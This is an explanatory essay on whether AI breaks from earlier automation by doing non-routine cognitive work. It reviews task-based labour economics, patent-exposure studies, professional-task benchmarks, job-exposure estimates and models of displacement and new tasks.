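# Is AI unlike past automation because it targets non-routine cognitive work?

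## Routine and non-routine work, and what earlier technology did to each

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. For most of its history, this was physical work, and from the second half of the twentieth century it also included clerical work that followed fixed rules. Economists came to expect that people would keep doing judgment, analysis and creative work, and that workers displaced by machines could often find jobs doing it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good part of this work, mainly through large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text. Economists disagree about whether AI therefore breaks from earlier automation or continues it.

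### Tasks, rules and Polanyi's paradox

Most of the research starts from tasks. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a piece of work that yields some output, and a skill as something a worker has and can apply to many tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks. An accountant adds up figures, explains them to clients and decides which ones look wrong, and a machine that does the adding may leave the rest of the job unchanged.

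Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used tasks to explain why firms and industries that took up computers also employed more college graduates, a pattern nobody had explained well. They traced the computer back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from a program on punched cards. The computers of 2003 were much faster, but they too followed stored instructions that fixed in advance what to do in every contingency. A task is routine, in this sense, if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. The distinction has little to do with how dull or frequent a task is. Driving through city traffic, for example, counted as non-routine in 2003 even though millions of people did it every day.

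Combining this distinction with the one between manual and cognitive work gives four categories. The examples and the expected effects of computers come from Autor, Levy and Murnane.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace much of the labour. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. Computers strongly complement the worker. |
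| **Manual** | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Janitorial services, truck driving. Computers do little either way. |

To complement a worker is to make that worker's own effort more valuable. A lawyer who can search the whole case law in minutes writes a better brief, and still has to write it. The argument fits into one equation:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} \, L_N^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

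Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ is non-routine labour and $C$ is computer capital. Because $C$ and $L_R$ are added together in the same bracket, a computer can replace a worker in any routine task, and the pay for a unit of routine work cannot stay above the price of the computing that replaces it. As that price falls, firms buy more $C$ and the bracket grows. One more unit of non-routine labour adds $\beta\,((L_R+C)/L_N)^{1-\beta}$ to output, and this amount rises as the bracket grows. Pay therefore falls for routine work and rises for non-routine work, and people who can do both move to non-routine work. These results depend on $C$ being absent from the second term. Much of the present dispute about AI is over whether computers can also replace $L_N$, in which case the rise in pay for non-routine work no longer follows.

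US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model fairly well. Autor and colleagues scored each kind of task against the jobs of 1960, setting that year's average at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, had risen to the 62nd percentile, and the average for non-routine analytic work to the 59th. Routine cognitive work stayed slightly above the 50th percentile through 1980, then fell to the 44th by 1998. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest, and small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. These are correlations, so they don't prove that computers caused the shifts. Autor and colleagues nevertheless estimated that the model could explain about 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

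Non-routine work was hard to program because people cannot fully explain how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," which Autor later named Polanyi's paradox. A person reads a scrawled cheque or recognises a friend's face at once but cannot list the steps, and a programmer needs those steps however fast the machine is. The obstacle remained even after the real price of computing had fallen more than a trillion-fold, so non-routine work seemed likely to stay protected from automation.

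Autor and colleagues treated this limit as possibly temporary, writing that non-routine cognitive tasks did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computers. They noted in passing that engineers were developing neural networks, software that recognises patterns, but said these programs had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Neural networks have since removed the need for someone to write down the rules by inferring the patterns from examples.

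### The argument that AI is different

The claim that AI is unlike past automation takes over this scheme and adds a piece of history to it. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Earlier technology spared non-routine thinking work.
2. AI can do non-routine thinking work.
3. Workers adjusted to earlier technology because machines left that work to them.

These three premises together imply that AI breaks the pattern by which workers adjusted to earlier technology. The conclusion depends on all three. For example, if people found new jobs mainly because rising incomes created demand for new services of every sort, the old pattern might still hold no matter how much thinking work AI could do.

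Some economists, including Anton Korinek and Erik Brynjolfsson, emphasize how AI differs from past automation. David Autor, who helped write the older theory of routine and non-routine work, partly agrees. Daron Acemoglu and Tyler Cowen lean toward seeing AI as a continuation of earlier technology.

### Patents and thinking work since 1850

Before the computer, technology seems to have left even routine thinking work to people. Autor and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century machinery sharply increased the demand for clerks, because railways and large factories produced paperwork that only people could handle. Computers reversed this by taking over calculating and filing from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators.

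Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, trace the change over a much longer period by measuring how far each decade's inventions overlapped with the work of each US occupation. Official descriptions of what workers do begin only in 1939, so they had a language model with web search list about fourteen tasks for every census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. They also used a language model to summarise the patents. They then turned the tasks and patent summaries into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and measured the distance between each patent and each task. They count a task as exposed to a patent if the pair is among the closest 5 percent.

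The matches look sensible. Patents for the automatic telephone exchange are matched to telephone operators, and a patent for a calculating machine is matched to accountants who prepare financial statements. Exposure does not necessarily mean replacement, since a calculating machine may well have made an accountant more useful. To see whether exposure raised or lowered employment, Liu and colleagues compared it with later census employment data. When an occupation's exposure was one standard deviation higher, its employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over the decade. The gap was smaller when the inventions affected only a few of the occupation's tasks, which Liu and colleagues interpret as workers turning to the tasks that remained.

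Christina Patterson, an economist who commented on Liu and colleagues in the same volume, asked a language model for the tasks of a telephone operator in the 1920s. It listed twelve, including plugging cords and monitoring lights, and most were fragments of the one task of connecting calls. Patterson suggested that when lists divide a job's core task this way, exposure in a few tasks may just mean that the technology missed the core task. William Kerr, the other commentator, worried that language models might project present-day knowledge onto the past. The paper's results held up with other language models for the twentieth century but were weaker for the nineteenth, so the early part of the series is less trustworthy.

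Cognitive tasks made up about 8 percent of the matches between patents and tasks in 1850 and about 36 percent by 2010, while the manual share fell from about 88 to 60 percent, according to *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study. The exact rate of change means little, because the study uses a separate cutoff for each decade to allow for changes in language, and its authors warn against reading much into slow movements of the series. The rise in the cognitive share since the 1980s does fit what else is known about that period, when software became the largest source of exposure.

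The effect on jobs also changed. Occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology went on to gain employment between 1910 and 1970, but to lose it between 1960 and 2020. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with losses in both periods, and exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear link with employment in either. The cognitive results are less solid than the manual ones because, over twenty-year spans, both the early gain and the later loss become statistically weak after controlling for how concentrated the exposure was. The two periods also overlap in the 1960s, so the results don't show exactly when the change happened. But the change from gains to losses appears over ten-year spans in every version of the estimate, and the arrival of business computing is an obvious possible cause.

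Liu and colleagues followed age groups from one census to the next and found that older workers lost most. Among people aged 46 to 65 at the start, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with roughly 11 percent lower employment in the occupation ten years later. The figure was about 7 percent for those aged 26 to 45 and about 2 percent for those aged 16 to 25, the last too small to distinguish from zero. When comparing workers with the same concentration of exposure, the gap between old and young largely disappears over ten years, partly because younger workers gained more when some of their tasks were not exposed, but it remains large over twenty. Liu and colleagues attribute the age gap to experience being partly specific to a technology, so that it loses value when a new one arrives. The census data do not fit a smooth adjustment in which young people avoid a shrinking trade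 and older workers stay until they retire.

The study ends with a forecast about AI that rests on assumptions, so it is not evidence of AI's effects. For a century, technology had favoured occupations with more education and higher pay. Liu and colleagues predict that AI will partly reverse this, with demand for the most educated occupations falling by about 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated over the next decade. They assumed that AI can fully take over cognitive tasks that need less than a year of training, half take over those that need one to five years, and take over none that need more. They also assumed that AI would get cheaper as fast as computer hardware did, by about 14 percent a year. Occupations with a lot of cognitive work lose ground in the forecast because the model assumes that AI replaces such work. When they used other researchers' list of exposed tasks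 instead of their own, the predicted decline nearly doubled, to 1.21 percent a year. The model also leaves out new tasks and predicts only how occupations will fare relative to one another, so it cannot be used to predict whether total employment will fall. Kerr doubted that AI could be treated as purely cognitive, given how much firms are investing in joining it to robots.

Liu and colleagues sort tasks into manual, cognitive and interpersonal, but do not divide cognitive work into routine and non-routine. A clerk's billing and a mechanic's diagnosis of a failed hydraulic system therefore fall in the same class. The diagnosis is one of their own examples, and they suggest that the related patent helped the mechanic. They think the losses after 1960 fell on "probably routine cognitive tasks". Other studies support this view, but Liu and colleagues' data cannot confirm it.

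The popular claim that machines took over manual work and left thinking to people is wrong for the last sixty years. The narrower claim, that they left non-routine thinking work to people, has not been ruled out. Task data up to 1998 and the long rise in professional jobs support it directly. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) puts managers, engineers, lawyers, teachers, doctors and other professionals at less than 10 percent of US jobs in 1880 and about 45 percent in 2024. That rise also had other causes, including more schooling and higher incomes.

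The narrower version is also partly true by definition. If routine work is whatever a machine can do by following written rules, then machines that follow written rules could do little else. Autor and colleagues mention a partial exception, cash machines, which replaced many of the functions of bank tellers without being able to check a signature or make conversation. The definition did not guarantee that the remaining work would be plentiful or that demand for it would grow, but both happened. Computers seem to have made non-routine thinking work more valuable, and AI could break that pattern by no longer raising the value of such work, well before it eliminated any profession.

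### Earlier alarms and the pace of change

People feared that machines would leave them without work long before the computer. Aristotle remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would not need servants. In 1811 the Luddites, skilled English textile workers, feared that new machines and the unskilled labourers who ran them would take their living. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes wrote of a new disease, "technological unemployment", which would spread because people were learning to save labour faster than they could find new uses for it. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on automation. According to Deming and colleagues, it concluded that the United States should have a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the coming wave of job losses. That wave did not come, and sixty years later a substantially larger share of the population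 had a job. The fear returned in the 2010s, when Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers could take over nearly half of US employment.

Keynes worried about the economy as a whole, while the Luddites worried about their own trade. Machines did take over weaving, so it is odd to list the Luddites among those whose fears proved wrong.

Deming and colleagues compare the size of these upheavals by sorting US jobs into twenty broad groups and adding up how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, whether up or down. They call the sum "churn". Sales jobs, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points. Churn was highest from 1940 to 1970, when farm work was still disappearing, cars were displacing railways and offices were hiring more clerks. It was lower from 1990 to 2017 than in any period since 1880, even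 though the personal computer and the internet spread during those years.

Even the large changes took decades. Farming employed more than 40 percent of American workers in 1880, and that share fell by about 4 percentage points a decade until 1970. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, yet only 3 percent of US homes had electric light twenty years later, and by the early 1920s only half of factory capacity ran on electricity. Deming and colleagues expect any effect of AI to take decades as well. They also found that change sped up after the pandemic, but could not tell whether technology was the reason.

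Historically low churn in recent decades is not enough reason to stop worrying, although ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), a report from a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, treated it as one. Churn measures only movement between broad groups of occupations, so it misses even a complete change in a job's tasks if the title stays the same. Autor and colleagues had found that such changes within occupations accounted for almost half of the effect of computers on the demand for education. Churn also leaves out how hard it is for workers to move, which for farm workers often meant leaving for a city. And low churn up to 2017 reflects the technology of those years, so it may not continue with later technology.

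The failed alarms are evidence against the common inference that if machines can do a given share of today's tasks, there will be that much less work for people. Anyone who makes this inference about AI needs to explain why it should hold now when it did not before. The economic historians Schneider and Vipond (2023) agree in *The Past and Future of Work* that technology has created more jobs than it destroyed over the last two hundred years. They add that many workers lost their jobs along the way or saw their skills lose value, and that the short histories in books about automation tend to leave this out, which makes the past look better than it was.

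The argument from the three premises gives a reason why this time might differ, so the record of failed predictions cannot refute it. Keynes and the 1964 commission were wrong about economies in which machines could not do non-routine thinking work. If their predictions failed because workers moved into such work, AI may remove the condition that made them fail. If they failed for other reasons, the record is a better guide. Counting the failed predictions, of which there are only a handful, does not help decide between these explanations. Schneider and Vipond, discussing how to choose the right precedent, similarly argue that an economist in 1750 with excellent data on the recent past and the statistical tools of the 2020s could not have predicted the century that followed.

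## Whether AI can do non-routine thinking work

### Two meanings of non-routine

In ordinary speech, non-routine work is work that needs judgment, as when a doctor weighs an odd symptom against a normal test result. Autor, Levy and Murnane define it as work for which nobody can write full rules. For decades the two definitions covered much the same tasks, so the difference hardly mattered. It matters now because whether a task meets the second definition depends on how people build software. A new method can make a task programmable even though the task and the judgment it calls for have not changed.

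Learning from examples is such a method. A neural network for reading handwritten digits starts with many adjustable values, called weights, usually set at random. It guesses which digit an image shows. A training program compares the guess with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of labelled images, the network can read handwriting that was not among its examples. Its weights now contain something like a rule that nobody wrote and nobody can easily extract. Large language models learn in a similar way by predicting the next piece of a text, and developers then train them further on answers that people or automatic checks have marked as good or bad.

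Developers therefore need examples, or some way to tell a good result from a bad one, instead of the rules they once needed. There are huge numbers of contracts, computer programs and case reports, so developers could train AI on that kind of work early. The method is less useful for decisions such as whether to merge two companies, because there are few comparable cases and nobody learns how the alternative would have turned out.

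It remains open whether a system trained this way exercises judgment. Richard Susskind, a legal scholar, and his son Daniel, an economist, argue in *The Future of the Professions* (2015) that the answer matters little for the future of work. Clients, they argue, mostly want a result, such as a valid will or a correct diagnosis, and a machine can produce it without working the way an expert does. They call the belief that a machine must copy how experts think to do expert work the "AI fallacy". Their favourite example is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. Daniel Susskind's *A World Without Work* (2020) applies this argument to the older economics of automation, which had assumed that machines could do only those tasks that people could explain how to do.

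The argument is convincing where someone can judge the result on its own. It is weaker where the reasons are part of the product, as in a court's decision, which the losing side needs to understand to appeal. Many clients also cannot tell good professional work from bad, so they rely on knowing that a qualified person did it properly. But if only the results matter, testing can show how well AI does professional tasks.

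### How well AI does the tasks

Medical diagnosis is a good test because it was one of the original examples of non-routine cognitive work and usually has a right answer. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of a system called MAI-DxO in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO has to gather evidence step by step, whereas most medical AI takes in all of a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask about the patient's history and order tests, then revise their hypotheses and order more tests as they learn more.

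MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of the hardest cases, a set of 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, EconoTimes reported in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36 percent when they could use textbooks and online references, as they would at work, and in 22 percent when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

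The physicians in the study were generalists working alone, not the teams of specialists who would probably see many of the harder patients. This limitation explains less of the gap on the emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study of emergency room diagnoses that found a smaller gap. An OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians.

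In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor noted that some researchers suspected systems that learn from examples would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. The 304 journal cases also bear on this doubt, since they consist largely of exceptions.

None of this shows that patients would do better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios, and that strong scores have not consistently led to results in clinics. Microsoft's study was also a simulation and did not measure treatment or recovery.

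Diagnosis is only one task, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built a test called GDPval to cover many more. Its tasks, such as writing a lawyer's brief or producing an engineer's design, come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and completed them. Other professionals in the same field then compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which, according to Gizmodo. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

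When OpenAI released GDPval in 2025, the highest-scoring model was Claude Opus 4.1, from its rival Anthropic, at 47.6 percent. In April 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 84.9 percent for its GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have come out since. A score of 85 percent does not mean that AI can do 85 percent of these jobs. The score also doesn't measure how bad the other 15 percent are, and a slightly clumsy brief does a law firm much less harm than one that cites the wrong statute.

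Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covered a far larger part of the labour market. They took the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation and kept those on which a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time, which excluded purely physical work. They collected concrete examples of more than 6,000 of these tasks, had 41 language models attempt the examples, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the results from 1 to 9, as a manager might. A 7 meant the manager could use the result without editing.

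The models reached at least a 7 in 60 percent of cases. They matched or exceeded the average worker in about 50 percent and did better than the average worker in 27 percent. These averages include small and outdated models. Success also fell surprisingly slowly as tasks got longer. If $T$ is the number of minutes a person would need, the estimated chance of a usable result is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.02\,-\,0.27\log_{10}T)}}$$

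which comes to about 63 percent for a one-hour task and 57 percent for a ten-hour one. Earlier tests, mostly on software and research tasks, had found a much steeper fall. A steep curve would mean that a small improvement in AI suddenly brings a whole class of longer tasks within reach, which Mertens and colleagues compare to a crashing wave. Their own results look more like a rising tide. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models went from about 60 to 70 percent on tasks of an hour and a half. If that pace continued, they would produce usable work on 88 to 97 percent of the tasks by 2030, a projection that Mertens and colleagues treat as an upper bound because progress may slow.

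Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report a much harder test. They chose fields in which they expect the most capable AI to earn the most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12 percent. The choice of tasks presumably explains much of the gap between 12 and 85 percent, so neither score represents professional work in general. Scores on hard tests have also risen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's September 2026 model, reports a score of 98 percent on an updated version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 had scored 35 percent on the set in April.

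As a statement about tasks, then, the second premise holds for a large share of non-routine thinking work, though not for all of it.

### Which jobs contain such tasks

Estimates of how many jobs a technology could affect predate language models. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Frey and Osborne, revived the old fear of automation in the 2010s with one such estimate. They asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, originality, persuasion and similar qualities each one required. They estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was in occupations with a better than 70 percent chance of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two.

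Frey and Osborne already expected machine learning to automate some non-routine work. But they expected creative and social intelligence to remain hard for machines, so they rated most well-paid professions as unlikely to be automated. They put the probability of automation at 3.5 percent for lawyers and less than 1 percent for physicians, compared with 94 percent for paralegals and accountants.

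In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a working paper published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone with the same job title as doing the same work. Using a survey of what individual workers actually did, they found that many people in occupations rated high-risk also did things that machines could not, such as dealing with others face to face. This lowered the estimated share of jobs at high risk to 9 percent, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

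The objection about job titles still holds, and it is why later researchers mostly score tasks. The 9 percent figure holds up less well, because Arntz and colleagues kept Frey and Osborne's assessment of what machines could do and changed only how they applied it to workers. Like the 47 percent figure, it is based on an assessment made before language models.

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues scored tasks by their exposure to language models. A task got a 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if this would need extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and the most exposed workers tended to be well paid and to have degrees. This nearly reversed Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking. But the two sets of scores don't measure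 the same risk, because halving the time a task takes is much easier than doing the whole task.

Anthropic has compared the scores with what people use its Claude models for. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but work-related use of Claude covered only 33 percent. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checking may hold use back, and Claude's data leaves out tasks that people give to other companies' models. The most exposed quarter of workers by this measure earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure. Over 17 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. But the most exposed occupations also include customer service and data entry, which the older theory classed as routine, so AI is taking on both routine and non-routine thinking work.

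An occupation's exposure also depends on how much of its work consists of text, not only on how well AI handles that text. In ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, the models produced usable results least often on legal tasks (just under 50 percent) and most often on installation, maintenance and repair tasks (69 percent). Repairers' written work is probably simpler than lawyers', and they do much less of it.

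Four institutions have published widely quoted estimates of how many jobs AI could affect. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave its estimates in *Gen-AI* (2024), and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, revised its own in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025). The OECD published its estimates in *Employment Outlook 2023* and a 2024 report on regional job markets. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs published theirs in research notes.

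| Institution | What it counts | Earlier estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Jobs whose required abilities overlap strongly with those of AI | 2024: about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies | Still about 40% worldwide in early 2026 |
| ILO | Jobs with tasks that generative AI could do | 2023: 2.3% of jobs worldwide open to automation, 13% to augmentation | 2025: 25% with some exposure, 3.3% in the highest class |
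| OECD | First jobs at the highest risk from any automation technology, then workers exposed to generative AI | 2023: 27% of jobs in member countries | 2024: about 26% of workers could do at least a fifth of their tasks in half the time |
| Goldman Sachs | First work that AI could take over, then workers who would lose their jobs | 2023: the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide | 2025: 6 to 7% of US workers, if adoption becomes widespread |

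Only the last figure in the table is an estimate of job losses, and it depends on an assumption about adoption. The IMF thought roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit from AI. The ILO's newer index also counts jobs with slight exposure, so its 25 percent figure does not mean that exposure grew tenfold in two years. The ILO also finds that clerical workers are the most exposed, which counts against the idea that AI mainly threatens professionals.

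### Replacing workers and helping them

People may keep doing a task that AI can do, but do it faster with AI's help. The best-known evidence of this comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant used the customer's messages to suggest replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. The researchers compared agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it, and estimated that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average.

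New and less skilled agents gained the most, improving by 34 percent in an earlier version of the study. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

The reason is probably closely connected to Polanyi's paradox. The assistant learned which replies tended to work from past conversations, including those of the best agents, who could not have written down everything they did. It then passed part of that skill on to beginners. This helps beginners but may make experts' skill less scarce and so less valuable. A company whose agents solve 15 percent more problems an hour also needs fewer agents, unless customers bring more problems. So a tool can reduce the demand for workers even when it leaves every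 decision to them.

Companies that sell AI can see how customers use it, though only for their own products. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where a user hands over a task, and augmentation, where a user learns, gets feedback or works through a task with Claude. In January 2025, 56 percent of conversations on its public website and app were augmentation and 41 percent were automation. Automation had moved ahead by August, but by November augmentation led again, 52 percent to 45. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory across conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more interactively, but it still thinks the underlying trend is toward automation.

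Businesses that connect their own software to Claude mostly use it for automation. Office and administrative work, such as handling email and processing documents, rose 3 percentage points from August to November, to 13 percent of this business use. Anthropic also increasingly finds the main tasks of customer service jobs in business traffic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw AI help people in customer service, which is compatible with Anthropic's finding because a firm can begin by giving its staff AI suggestions and later let the software answer the easier customers by itself.

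The categories "augmentation" and "automation" describe how someone uses the software, which is a poor guide to what happens to jobs. When a manager works through a report with Claude, the use counts as augmentation even if a human assistant used to write that report. Handing Claude a tedious programming test counts as automation, even if the programmer then spends the afternoon on design.

AI could raise or lower the skill a job requires, depending on which tasks remain. Anthropic estimated what would be left of various jobs without the tasks people already use Claude for. Travel agents would need less skill, because they would lose complicated planning but still handle ticket purchases and payments. Property managers would need more, since they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. The estimate only subtracts tasks from a list, and doesn't account for how employers might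 reorganize the work, such as by merging the remaining tasks into another job.

### Test tasks and real jobs

Sceptics of these results point out that a test gives the model a clear task, while much of a professional's skill is working out what the task is. In the original GDPval, a model got instructions and a single attempt. The Decoder noted that real workflows still need human review, repeated revision and integration with other work. A lawyer who asks for a memo on a certain clause, for example, has already decided that the clause is the problem. That decision needs judgment in the everyday sense, and a model could do very well on GDPval without making such a decision.

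The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the workers' ratings, since Mertens and colleagues gave the models written tasks. It applies less to MAI-DxO, which had to choose its own questions and tests, though someone had already established that the person was ill and that the case had a diagnosis to find. Anthropic also found that, in actual use, Claude's success rate is lower on tasks that would take a person longer, which gives some reason for caution about longer work.

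An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and tools, and checks its work along the way. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that agents undermine the conclusion of task-based studies that a job survives because a person has to coordinate its parts. In their example, one reviewer corrects the mistakes of fifty bookkeeping agents, each about 80 percent as good as a human bookkeeper. The employer then has little reason to keep bookkeepers for the remaining fifth of the work.

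Gupta and Kumar's example is plausible, but their numbers give it little support. They predict that 93 percent of the 236 occupations they studied will face at least a moderate risk of displacement in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. The prediction comes from a formula with assumed adoption rates. To judge whether an agent could handle a task within a job's workflow, they searched the task's description for words such as "negotiate" or "diagnose" and lowered the score when they found one. Consulting clients to resolve problems after a sale contains none of these words, so it counted as fully within an agent's reach. They acknowledge this weakness.

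Employers can also change the job to suit the machine. A firm that wants software to handle its expense claims can require every claim to use the same form, so that people rarely need to work out what is being claimed. Tasks that are poorly specified today may therefore not stay that way, although a patient's account of an illness is harder to standardise than an expense claim. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on such accounts at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. EconoTimes reported in October that the study had no start date.

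## Whether workers could adjust as they did before

In the past, workers who lost tasks to machines usually found other work eventually, or their children did. According to the third premise, one reason is that machines left non-routine cognitive work to people. To test this premise, we need to know what creates work for people after machines take over some of their tasks.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

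Economists on both sides mostly answer with the same model. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, line up all the tasks in an economy from $N-1$ to $N$, with those at which people have the greatest advantage over machines at the far end. Machines do the tasks up to a point $I$, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share, which is the part of income that goes to workers, equals the stretch of the line that people still hold:

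$$\text{total pay} = \text{output} \times \text{labour share}, \qquad \text{labour share} = N - I$$

Automation raises $I$ and cuts the labour share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But it also makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks that suit people raise $N$ and restore the labour share.

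Automation alone can therefore raise or lower total pay. If it cuts the labour share from 60 to 57 percent, total pay rises by 4.5 percent when output grows by 10 percent, but falls by about 3 percent when output grows by only 2 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that workers have most to fear from "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replace people without saving much money.

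The same logic applies to a single product. Suppose it needs five one-hour tasks, and AI takes over four of them at almost no cost. Each unit then needs one hour of human work instead of five, so total hours rise only if sales more than quintuple. If wages were the only cost before and competition passes the saving on to buyers, the price falls to a fifth. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with an elasticity, $\varepsilon$. If it is constant, hours change by a factor of $5^{\varepsilon-1}$. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise elevenfold and hours more than double. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales more than double, but hours fall by 55 percent.

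If AI takes the fifth task as well, people's working hours on the product fall to zero, however high demand is. So a long record of sales and employment growing under partial automation is a poor guide to what happens when no tasks are left for people. Workers could still move to other products if those need human work.

American farming shows how such moves happened. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. Production and jobs moved to industry, where the labour share was higher and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this rise to new tasks. The new jobs of the nineteenth century included engineers and managers, but also line workers, machinists, repairmen and conductors.

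The third premise is therefore too narrow. Displaced workers needed work that machines could not yet do, and for a long time much of it was manual or clerical. Non-routine thinking work became more important for displaced workers later, when computers took over clerical work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States from 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent, so the two effects almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, the reduction from displacement grew to 0.70 percent a year and the increase from new tasks fell to 0.35 percent. They inferred new tasks, rather than observing them directly, from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, so a rise in firms' market power, for example, could be mistaken for automation. If the estimates are roughly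 right, new tasks were offsetting less of the displacement even before language models arrived.

### Arguments for a break

New tasks help workers only while people do them better than machines. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who is on leave at Anthropic, doubts that people will keep this advantage. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work into tasks much more basic than those in a job description, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They argue that new jobs only recombine these basic tasks. For example, a prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, decides what result is wanted, reads the output and judges whether to try again. People did all of this long before language models. If machines master the basic tasks, they may be able to learn a new job as fast as people can.

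Korinek and Suh rank basic tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, wages collapse when machines reach it and can do every task that people can, which is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their simulations of AGI within 20 years or within five, wages collapse even though the economy grows about ten times as fast as in a business-as-usual scenario. Wages can also fall before AGI if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many workers competing for the remaining tasks. In one such scenario, wages later recover.

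The collapse in wages follows from the assumed limit on task complexity, but nobody has measured how complex human tasks are or how many are highly complex. There are also other reasons to employ people. Korinek and Suh show that wages could keep growing under full automation if society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Someone would have to keep paying people to do these jobs even though machines could do them for less.

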